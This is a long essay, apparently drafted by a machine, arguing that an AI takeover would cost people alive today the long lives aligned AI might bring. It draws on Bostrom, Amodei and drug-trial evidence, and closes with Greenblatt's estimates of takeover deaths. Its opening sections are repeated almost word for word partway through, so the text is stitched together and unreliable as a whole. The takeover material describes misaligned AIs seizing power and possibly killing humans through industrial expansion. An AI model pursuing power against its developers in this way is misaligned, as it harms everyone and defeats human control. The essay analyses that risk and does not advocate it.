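# What people alive today would lose in an AI takeover: the person-affecting argument from missed life extension and abundance

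## The argument and the moral views it addresses

An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, against their developers' intentions. Aligned AI, the hoped-for alternative, reliably does what its developers or users legitimately intend and does not seek power against them. Philosophers who write about catastrophes on this scale usually focus on humanity's long-run future, but the lost-benefits argument is about people alive today. If aligned AI could give them very long, healthy and rich lives, a takeover would deprive them of those lives, not only of the ordinary years they had left.

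The argument responds to an apparent gap between how two moral views value the loss if a takeover killed everyone. Someone who cares only about existing people would seem to count the loss as about eight billion shortened lives. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculated this loss for human extinction in general. With 7.6 billion people alive, a mean age of 38 and a worldwide life expectancy of 70.5, people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in all. A longtermist, who thinks that effects on the very long-run future are among the most important features of what people do now, would also count future lives. The philosopher Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, imagines an Earth that supports ten billion people per century for a billion years, or 10^17 lives. At 70 years each, those lives come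 to nearly thirty million times Lewis's total.

With totals that far apart, the two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how much a takeover matters. But Lewis acknowledged in his caveats that the smaller total leaves out the extremely long and happy lives that some survivors might go on to enjoy. EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* likewise bases the present-focused case on lives cut short and the victims' suffering, without mentioning what the victims might otherwise have gained.

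### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Aligned AI would greatly lengthen and enrich the lives of people now alive.
2. A takeover would deprive them of those benefits.
3. A deprivation of that kind counts on person-affecting views, because it falls on particular people who already exist.
4. So a takeover is much worse for those people, and much worse on person-affecting views, than its direct death toll shows.

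The direct death toll here means the people a catastrophe kills, valued at the ordinary years they had left.

Premise 1 is a forecast about technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most developed recent version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects superintelligent AI to cure diseases and reverse ageing, and treats a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years as a conservative assumption. The argument doesn't require certainty about this, because even a chance of such a life has value, and a takeover would destroy that chance.

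Premise 2 covers survivors as well as the dead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25%. The survivors would have lost control of the world. How much of the medicine and wealth they received would depend on the AIs in charge, so many of them could lose most of what aligned AI could have provided.

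The argument's moral conclusion depends on premise 3, which is easy to accept too quickly. The premise compares a takeover with a world in which aligned AI arrives. Someone who instead compares a takeover with a world where nobody ever builds advanced AI will estimate a loss much closer to Lewis's 32.5 years per person, because the long lives never come in that world either. The premises therefore address how much living people would lose if AI goes badly instead of well, but not whether anyone should build it.

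### Person-affecting, impersonal and longtermist views

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular people, here mainly those who already exist. Suppose a couple could have a child who would be happy, and nobody else would gain or lose. On this view, having the child would not make the world better. The reasoning combines two claims that many people find intuitive: one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone, and existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the field, quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the idea: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

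An impersonal view also counts the good lives of people whose existence depends on what others choose to do. The best-known version is the total view, on which the value of a population is the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. A world of 100 people at well-being level 10 is as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, since each contains 1,000 units. The couple's child makes the world better by the value of the child's life.

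Thornley gives an example of how longtermism, a claim about priorities, can follow from the total view. A donor can give $4,500 to a malaria charity, which would save a child who goes on to live 70 more good years, or to a charity that works on nuclear risk, which would raise the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. With 10^17 future lives at stake, the expected gain from the second option is ten lives, or 700 years. A longtermist who adds up welfare in this way would give to the nuclear charity. A donor with a person-affecting view can reply that nearly all of those 700 years would go to people who do not exist and need never exist.

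The total view does not imply longtermism by itself. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers a model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century and each century has the same value. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the whole future is only four times that of one century, and even eliminating this century's risk adds only the value of one more century. Reducing risk now has astronomical value only under a further assumption, such as that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports this. The larger number in the puzzle is therefore less well supported than it looks, for reasons unrelated to population ethics.

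One reason to prefer a person-affecting view is that it never requires everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living for the sake of creating extra people. The total view does require this in some cases, if it would create enough extra people whose lives are also barely worth living. Thornley thinks such advantages are mostly an illusion and that impersonal views are better on balance. The lost-benefits argument is compatible with his position because it concerns only what follows if a person-affecting view is true. It also matters to people who are unsure whether one is. Lewis noted of his own estimate that the more a person-affecting view favours preventing extinction, the stronger the case for preventing it looks to someone who divides their confidence between moral theories.

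### Which people count

People with person-affecting views disagree about whose welfare matters. Presentists count only people alive now, while necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever the agent decides. Lewis illustrates the difference with a bomb on a thousand-year timer. All its victims are unborn when someone plants it, so a presentist doesn't count them, but a necessitarian can. If a takeover were twenty years off, presentists and necessitarians would disagree about the children born in the meantime.

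Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that almost any action with a significant effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people are born. Speeding up or slowing down AI would surely do this. On a strict reading, then, hardly anyone not yet conceived will exist "whatever the agent decides", so the necessitarian counts much the same people as the presentist.

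Some philosophers avoid this by treating different possible people as counterparts. Suppose a parent can create either a healthy child with welfare 100 or a different, unhealthy child with welfare 1. On what Thornley calls narrow views, either choice is permissible, because neither child exists in both outcomes. On wide views, the two children count as counterparts, and the parent has to create the healthy one. Someone with a wide view can still count the children born before a takeover, even though their identities depend on what happens now. I doubt the choice between narrow and wide views makes much difference to the lost-benefits argument.

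## The argument and the moral views it addresses

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, against their developers' intentions. Aligned AI systems, the hoped-for alternative, reliably do what their developers or users legitimately intend and don't seek power against them. The lost-benefits argument is about people alive today, whereas philosophers who write about catastrophes on this scale often focus on humanity's long-run future. If aligned AI could give people alive today very long, healthy and rich lives, they would lose those lives in a takeover, as well as the ordinary years they had left.

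The argument responds to a puzzle about how much would be lost if a takeover killed everyone. Someone who cares only about existing people would seem to value the loss at about eight billion shortened lives. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated this loss for human extinction in general. With 7.6 billion people then alive, a mean age of 38 and a worldwide life expectancy of 70.5, each person would lose 32.5 years, for a total of 247 billion years of life. A longtermist, who thinks that effects on the very long-run future are among the most important features of what people do now, starts from a much larger total. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, imagines an Earth that supports ten billion people per century for a billion years, or 10^17 lives. At 70 years each, those lives add up to nearly thirty million times Lewis's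 figure.

With totals that far apart, two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how much a takeover matters. But the smaller total doesn't count the extremely long and happy lives that some of the people who survive might go on to enjoy. Lewis acknowledged this omission in his caveats to the estimate.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Aligned AI would greatly lengthen and enrich the lives of people now alive.
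2. A takeover would deprive them of those benefits.
3. A deprivation of that kind counts on person-affecting views, because it falls on particular people who already exist.
4. So a takeover is much worse for those people, and much worse on person-affecting views, than its direct death toll shows.

The direct death toll here means the people a catastrophe kills, valued at the ordinary years they had left.

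Premise 1 is a forecast about technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a detailed version of it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects superintelligent AI to cure diseases and reverse ageing, and treats a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years as a conservative assumption. The argument works even if the forecast is uncertain, because a chance of such a life is also worth something and a takeover would destroy that chance.

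Premise 2 also covers people who would survive a takeover. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25%. The survivors would have lost control of the world, and the AIs in charge would decide how much medicine and wealth they received. Many survivors could therefore lose most of what aligned AI would have offered them.

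The moral conclusion depends on Premise 3, which is easy to accept too quickly. It compares a takeover with a world in which aligned AI arrives. Comparing a takeover instead with a world where nobody ever builds advanced AI gives a figure much closer to Lewis's 32.5 years per person, since the long lives may never come in that world either. The premises therefore concern how much difference it makes to living people whether AI goes well or badly, which is a separate question from whether anyone should build it.

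### Person-affecting, impersonal and longtermist views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, here mainly those who already exist. If a couple could have a happy child, and nobody else would gain or lose, having the child would not make the world better on this view, because staying childless would not be worse for anyone. This reasoning combines two claims that many people find intuitive: one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone, and existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the field, quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the idea: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

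An impersonal view also counts the good lives of people whose existence depends on how others act. The best-known version is the total view, which values a population by multiplying the number of people by their average quality of life. A world of 100 people at well-being level 10 is as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, since each contains 1,000 units of well-being. On this view, the couple's child makes the world better by the value of the child's life.

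Longtermism is a claim about priorities, and Thornley gives an example of how it can follow from the total view. A donor has $4,500. If she gives it to a malaria charity, it saves a child who lives 70 more good years. If she gives it to a charity that works on nuclear risk, it raises the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. With 10^17 future lives at stake, that increase is worth ten lives in expectation, or 700 years. A longtermist who adds up welfare in this way gives the money to the nuclear charity. A donor with a person-affecting view can reply that nearly all of those 700 years would go to people who do not exist and do not need to.

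The total view does not imply longtermism by itself. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, the expected value of the whole future is only four times that of one century, and even removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than one extra century. The stakes are astronomical only with a further assumption, such as that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports this. The larger number in the puzzle is therefore less certain than it looks, for reasons that don't depend on population ethics.

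People prefer person-affecting views partly because most of them avoid a sacrifice that the total view sometimes requires. On the total view, there are cases in which everyone alive should accept a life barely worth living because this would create enough extra people whose lives are also barely worth living. Thornley thinks the advantages of person-affecting views are largely an illusion and that impersonal views are better on balance. The lost-benefits argument could hold even if he is right, because it concerns what follows if a person-affecting view is true. It therefore also bears on people who are unsure whether to accept such a view. Lewis made a similar point about his own estimate, arguing that if preventing extinction is good on a person-affecting view, rather than worthless, it looks better to anyone who divides their confidence between moral theories.

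### Which people count

People with person-affecting views disagree about whose welfare matters. Presentists count only people alive now, while necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever the agent decides. Lewis illustrates the difference with a bomb set to go off in a thousand years. None of its victims have been born when someone plants it, so a presentist gives their welfare no weight, but a necessitarian can count them all. If a takeover were twenty years away, presentists and necessitarians would disagree about the children born in the meantime.

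Bostrom (2003), however, notes in *Astronomical Waste* that any action with a significant effect on the future is very likely to change which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people come into existence. Speeding up or slowing down AI would surely do this. If "whatever the agent decides" is read strictly, hardly anyone not yet conceived will exist whatever the agent decides, so the necessitarian counts much the same people as the presentist.

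Some philosophers avoid this by treating different possible people as counterparts. Suppose a parent can create either a healthy child with welfare 100 or a different, unhealthy child with welfare 1. On what Thornley calls narrow views, either choice is permissible, because neither child exists in both outcomes. On wide views, the two children are counterparts, so the parent has to create the healthy one. Someone with a wide view can still count the children born before a takeover, even though their identities depend on what happens now. Counting them would add to the number of people with a great deal to lose, but the lost-benefits argument depends little on that number, because its force comes from how much each person loses.

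The split between symmetric and asymmetric views matters more. On symmetric views, the welfare of extra people does not count, whether their lives are good or bad. Thornley describes a woman named Nikita who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. On a symmetric view she acts wrongly, which is hard to believe. Many philosophers therefore prefer an asymmetric view, on which bad future lives count and good ones do not.

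In the discussion under Lewis's estimate, one commenter pointed out that an asymmetric view, if it also adds up welfare and treats all times alike, becomes in practice a view about preventing future suffering. Extinction might look welcome on this view, since it would rule out future human misery. Someone with this view can accept all four steps of the lost-benefits argument and still not know whether a takeover is worse overall than its alternative. They would have to estimate how many miserable lives each future contains, including any that the victorious AIs might create, and weigh them against what living people lose.

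### Where the argument comes from

*Astronomical Waste* is mostly about the total view. Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even on his most conservative assumptions. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of decades hardly matters compared with the risk of never colonising them. He estimated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

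He then asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should think, and the answer depended on life extension. If nobody then alive would live long enough to benefit from the technologies in question, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of roughly six billion lives. That is 240 billion life-years, very close to the figure Lewis reached fifteen years later. Bostrom considered a loss of this size comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it would be very important but would not dominate every other concern.

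But he thought it unwise to be that confident. Technological forecasts have often been too optimistic or too pessimistic, so he saw no good reason to give less than about a 1% chance to the breakthroughs that would let some current people live on. Those people might enjoy perhaps billions of subjective years, with greatly expanded mental capacities and access to astronomical resources. Unless additional years and capacities quickly diminish in value, even a 1% chance of such a life is enormously valuable, and extinction would eliminate that chance.

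The argument's strength depends heavily on how long extended lives would be. With the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's later paper, a 1% chance of life extension adds only about 14 years to the 40 that each person would lose anyway, making extinction roughly a third worse. A 50% chance adds nearly 700 years. The stakes for living people can therefore be very large in two ways. One is a small chance of a life far longer than 1,400 years, which matters only to someone with some willingness to let remote possibilities drive decisions. The other is a substantial chance of a life lasting many centuries, which requires real confidence in what aligned AI could do for medicine.

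Bostrom also saw that the person-affecting view raises the stakes of both catastrophe and delay. For a total utilitarian, it is enough that humanity eventually reaches the good future, so safety should always come before speed. A person-affecting utilitarian also needs the people alive now to reach it. Someone who dies of old age while waiting for safer technology loses the same long life that a catastrophe would have taken. In 2026, Bostrom built explicit timing models of this trade-off between safety and speed.

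### A loss that falls on living people

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, classifies philosophers' positions on human extinction. Nearly everybody agrees that it would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres traces the remaining disagreement to a distinction between Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. On equivalence views, anything bad about extinction lies in Going Extinct. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad because it rules out such things as future generations or a finished science. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be an improvement, although most condemn any violent means of bringing it about.

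In one of Torres's cases, a superintelligent AI persuades everyone, with good arguments, to stop having children, and humanity fades away over 120 years without anyone dying early. An equivalence theorist has no objection to this, but a further-loss theorist considers it a colossal tragedy. The same disagreement arises over Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far greater than the step from peace to 99%. Torres graphs badness against deaths, drawing the equivalence view as a line that climbs and then levels off at 100%, and the further-loss view as a line that jumps at that point.

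The lost-benefits argument counts a further loss beyond the suffering and the ordinary years of life lost. Torres lists transhumanism among the further-loss views because extinction would stop humans from becoming immortal and blissful "posthumans". But Torres attaches that loss to Being Extinct, while the lost-benefits argument attaches it to individuals. Each living person who misses out on aligned AI adds to the total, whether the takeover kills them or leaves them alive and powerless. The last person's death adds no loss beyond that person's own, so the line on Torres's graph would be steeper all the way up, with no leap at the end.

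Someone who holds an equivalence view, as Torres does with some qualifications, could accept much of that steeper line. They already count premature death as bad, and a death at 80 looks very premature if the alternative was a life of many centuries. But someone who also believes, with Epicurus, that death cannot harm the person who dies would conclude that a painless takeover does not harm the people it kills, however long they might have lived.

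## What aligned AI could give people alive today

The lost-benefits argument starts from a forecast that aligned AI would greatly lengthen and enrich the lives of people now alive. This will come true only if human biology allows much longer lives, AI delivers the treatments while today's people are still alive, the treatments reach most of the world's eight billion people, and those people want them. The argument would weaken most if biology allowed much less life extension than hoped. Forecasts of the extra years per person range from 20 to about 1,360, a 68-fold difference in total benefit, whereas the total would only halve if the treatments reached half of the people now alive.

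### A life without ageing

The high figure comes from Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years, which he bases on the death rate of healthy young adults. In developed countries, those aged 20 to 25 have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes. Bostrom assumes rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk at 0.07% permanently. If the chance of dying stays the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. So 1/0.0007 gives about 1,430 years, which he rounds to 1,400. He assumes that without superintelligence people would live another 40 years on average, because global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30.

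Lifespans would vary widely around this average. At a constant annual risk of 0.07%, a quarter of people would die within about 410 years and half within 990, while a few would live for several thousand. The average is also sensitive to the assumed risk. It would be 2,000 years at 0.05% and 1,250 at 0.08%.

Bostrom calls the estimate conservative because superintelligence could also reduce deaths from infections, accidents and suicidal depression. He also leaves out more radical possibilities, such as uploading minds to computers and keeping backup copies. But the calculation extends the death rate of young adults in rich, peaceful countries over a millennium, with no allowance for world wars or engineered pandemics. If each year also carried a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, the total risk of death would be 0.17% a year and life expectancy would fall to about 590 years.

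A more serious omission is that the treatments might slow ageing without stopping it. Among adults, the death rate roughly doubles every eight years, which is why so few people reach 100. Suppose a treatment gave someone the health of a 22-year-old and then slowed their ageing to a tenth of its present pace, so that their death rate doubled every 80 years. They would live only about another 250 years on average. So although the estimate is conservative about accidents, most of the 1,400 years depends on eliminating ageing almost completely or repairing its effects repeatedly.

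### More modest forecasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious about lifespan. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to direct laboratory experiments. He guesses that they would achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in five to ten years.

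Amodei reasons that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many discoveries come years later than they could have. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that a large supply of talented researchers would speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. He is very sceptical that they could fit a century of progress into a year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

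One result Amodei expects is a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He considers this on trend because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. The trend is weaker evidence than it sounds because last century's gains, as he acknowledges, came from preventing premature deaths, mostly in childhood. Saving a baby from an infection can add 70 years to a life without changing how people age, but someone saved from a heart attack at 85 will probably die of something else fairly soon. His evidence from animals is more relevant. Some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years. But many drugs that work in rats do nothing for people, and even a 50% increase is well short of a doubling.

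Amodei adds that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", where medicine improves fast enough to keep them alive for as long as they like. He says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself remains untreated. The table compares these possibilities from his 40-year starting point. The row for a 150-year lifespan applies to someone in their late thirties who gets the treatments in time.

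| Effect on ageing | Average years left | Multiple of 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| No life extension | 40 | 1 |
| Better medicine, ageing untreated (Bostrom's low case) | 60 | 1.5 |
| Lifespan of 150 (Amodei) | about 110 | nearly 3 |
| Youth restored, then ageing at a tenth of its present pace | about 250 | about 6 |
| Ageing stopped (Bostrom's main case) | 1,400 | 35 |

Even in the low case, the lost life extension would make a takeover that killed everyone 1.5 times as bad, measured in years of life lost. These multiples depend on the assumption that every year has the same value, however long someone has already lived, which many people would reject.

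Those years could also be better. Amodei expects AI to help cure most mental illness and ease everyday problems such as anxiety and poor concentration. Bostrom pictures doctors curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing lost neurons, while Amodei thinks prevention is likely but existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. If Amodei is right, some of the oldest people alive today would gain much less than average.

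### AI drugs in clinical trials

So far, AI has sped up finding drugs much more than proving that they help. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last updated in November, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that did better than a rival treatment in a head-to-head trial (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). Zasocitinib may not count as an AI discovery, though, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and there is no agreed standard for the label.

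Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs, is a clearer example. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that researchers used AI both to identify the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule, and that they had a candidate for preclinical testing in about 18 months. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a later 12-week trial, patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 ml of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml. The trial had only 71 patients, and seven dropped out because of liver toxicity. In September 2026, the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing.

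The wider record of AI-discovered drugs is mixed. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that they have tended to do better than traditional drugs in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but that this advantage might not last into later trials. One prominent candidate for treating the nerve disease ALS failed in an early-stage trial. A possible explanation is that AI has been most useful at the level of single molecules. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* gives the example of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from a huge, standardised database that biologists had built over decades. There is no such database for cancer or ageing, which involve many organs and develop over years.

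Clinical development takes up most of the time needed to produce a new drug. OpenAI puts its median length at 8.3 years, out of 12 to 15 years from first research to approval. Even if AI eliminated the time spent on earlier research, a new drug would still typically take more than eight years, and only 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 are eventually approved. Today's AI drugs come from much weaker tools than a superintelligent system, so their record doesn't show what such a system could do.

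### Why treatments for ageing are hard to test

Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. When a drug works very well, the evidence arrives sooner and regulators move faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks medicine could be transformed within a decade even if each drug took about a year.

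Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, a bone disease for which researchers have an unusually good animal model. In phase 3, 83.7% of osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough fractures happen. This costs $500 million to $1 billion, so investors have largely gone elsewhere.

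Treatments for ageing are especially hard to test, because a trial that measured deaths or years of healthy life would have to follow large numbers of people for decades. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

Amodei's point still partly holds for the most dramatic treatments. If a therapy gave 80-year-olds back their muscle strength and memory, doctors would notice within months. They could offer it without proving that it works for centuries, since patients could take it for the next ten years and then rely on later medicine. Teslo's objection is strongest against treatments that slow ageing a little, which also seem closest to being available, because their benefit is invisible at first and adds up over decades.

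Researchers hope to shorten the wait with surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict a later benefit. For ageing, the leading candidates are "clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from proteins or other markers in the blood. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that Insilico applied six independently built clocks to blood samples from 42 patients in the rentosertib trial. All six showed younger biological ages in the treated groups than in the placebo group. The effect was largest at week four, at between 2.7 and 3.5 years on some clocks.

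The agreement between the clocks is encouraging, but Insilico's researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the drug slowed ageing or only improved the lungs. The disease causes inflammation that affects the blood proteins the clocks measure, so a drug that helped only the lungs could produce the same result. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* also points out that nobody has mapped how the clocks relate to the mechanisms of ageing, so any clock might overstate or understate a treatment's effect.

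Regulators would also have to accept the new measurements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei calls for this, particularly for ageing, and warns that AI will overload a regulatory pipeline that typically takes drugs seven or eight years to pass through. But it took 12 years to qualify bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and slow procedures more than a lack of scientific ability. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) also calls for regulators to move faster, but says that a model's prediction is no substitute for evidence that a drug helps patients.

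It seems reasonable to expect aligned superintelligence to bring large advances against ordinary diseases. There is little evidence about whether anyone can stop ageing, so a 1,400-year life is better treated as a possibility of unknown likelihood than as the expected result.

### Who would live to benefit

Amodei thinks AI of the kind he described in 2024 is likely if more computing power keeps bringing steady improvement for another year or two. He leads a company that is trying to build it, which gives him both inside knowledge and a reason for optimism. If he is right and it arrives in 2028, his five to ten years of compressed progress would end between 2033 and 2038. If clinical trials and approval took as long as they do now, instead of shrinking to a year, the later treatments might not be available until the mid-2040s.

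About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, around 8% of today's population would die within ten years and 15% within twenty. The shares would probably be somewhat higher for long waits, because the people alive today will be older. So if AI arrives within a few years, most people now alive could benefit, although many of the oldest would miss out. If the treatments were fifty years away, half of the people now living would be over 80 or already dead, and the main beneficiaries would be today's children.

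To benefit from life extension, a person only needs to live until the first treatments that keep them alive long enough to receive the next ones, not until researchers have solved ageing completely. A ten-year delay in those first treatments might make little difference to a healthy 40-year-old, but it could easily determine whether a 75-year-old lives to receive them.

### Reaching poor countries

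The people who control an aligned AI system may not intend to share its benefits with everyone. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who gets what in his paper. Amodei discusses them, and is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease, because intelligence alone can't solve corruption and weak institutions.

He is most hopeful about health, where vaccination campaigns have already eradicated smallpox. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Some advances would make delivery easier, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. Treatments for ageing might be much harder to deliver, especially if patients needed regular repairs by skilled staff. Treating eight billion people within a decade would mean starting about 2.2 million new patients every day, and manufacturers would need to build the capacity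 first.

Cost is the other obstacle. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in developing countries, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. If population stayed constant, an income of $2,000 would grow to about $12,000 in ten years and reach today's American level in twenty. At 10% growth, which several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, reaching that level would take 38 years. Many people would die before they could afford expensive treatment themselves, so their access would depend on low prices or on governments and donors willing to pay.

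Prices might fall, since markets tend to make valuable technologies cheaper over time. Voters would probably demand access to treatments that kept them alive, and a drug that costs little to manufacture could spread quickly once someone had paid for the research. But the argument applies to most people now alive only if such treatments become affordable and widely available, which alignment alone does not ensure.

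### Would people want it?

Some people would refuse life extension. Amodei worries about an "opt-out problem" like the anti-vaccine movement, though he expects it to fade because most people end up adopting health technologies when the choice is their own. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to keep the time. If even very ill people value another year that highly, many would presumably want more years in good health. But the study considered only one year, so it can't show how people would feel about the later centuries of a thousand-year life.

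In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom grants that the prospects for radical life extension with aligned superintelligence look excellent, but he doubts that ordinary people would accept a serious risk of extinction to get it. He argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking that risk. Transformer quotes Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley who carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She would rather wait longer for a cure if waiting allowed a more careful approach to AI.

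These are objections to risking a takeover for the sake of long life. Someone who holds them could still gladly take a rejuvenation treatment that aligned AI had already produced. The argument's first premise requires only that people would want the treatment in that case. It doesn't require everyone to want to live for centuries, because a person who can stop whenever they choose still benefits from having the option.

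### Life extension without advanced AI

Aligned AI may not be the only way to get these benefits. If researchers could slow ageing without it, people alive today might live much longer and avoid the risk of a takeover. Some critics of the race to build advanced AI suggest moving money from AI research to longevity research, which they say carries virtually no risk of extinction. They roughly estimate that the AI industry spends $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research gets well under $10 billion.

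The usual reply is that people are bad at turning money into medical progress on demand, so advanced AI would do more for longevity per dollar even if longevity were the only goal. This has some merit, since OpenAI notes that the output of new treatments has not kept pace with growing technical power. But if slow and expensive trials are a large part of the problem, AI developers will face them too, and money can at least pay for trials. By Teslo's figures for osteoporosis, $200 billion would fund 200 to 400 very large trials. Researchers probably don't have that many ageing treatments worth testing, but a small fraction of the money could fund the long studies that private investors avoid.

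Bostrom accepts that weaker or more specialised AI, or medicine without AI, could produce an anti-ageing breakthrough, and thinks this is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. He works out how a fall in death rates would affect the best time to launch superintelligence, but does not estimate how likely such a fall is. This gap matters because drug developers can already use AI without building anything able to take over the world, as they did with rentosertib.

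If ordinary medicine would eventually give people long lives anyway, they need superintelligence less, and the case for building it soon is weaker. But they would lose no less in a takeover. Someone who would have lived to 150 without advanced AI would still lose 110 years if a takeover killed them at 40.

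## What a takeover would cost the living

The total loss to people alive today depends on how many of them a takeover would kill and how the survivors would live. Nobody has data on either, so the available figures are guesses. The guesses about deaths range from about half of humanity to nearly everyone, but how the survivors would live can matter more to the lost-benefits argument than how many there are.

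### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

The most detailed breakdown is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Greenblatt describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. His estimate that half of living people would die is an average over all the ways a takeover could go, not a prediction that half would survive. He also defines death broadly. It includes an AI altering someone without their consent until they are effectively a different person, or replacing them with a digital copy (an "upload") that they would reject even after thinking it over. He gives a 25% chance to extinction, which he defines as the takeover causing every human's death within 300 years.

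Greenblatt starts from a case in which AIs hold all the power and have no reason to keep anyone alive. In that case everyone dies, probably as a by-product of whatever the AIs build. His estimate is lower than 100% because AIs might have a reason to keep people alive, and he looks at three causes of death to see how much that reason would protect people.

The largest is industrial expansion. AIs that wanted to build as much as possible might boil the oceans, strip the biosphere for energy and materials, or take the whole planet apart. To spare people, the AIs would have to move them into shelters first, or do more of their building in space. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a very weak motive to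 keep humans alive might be enough.

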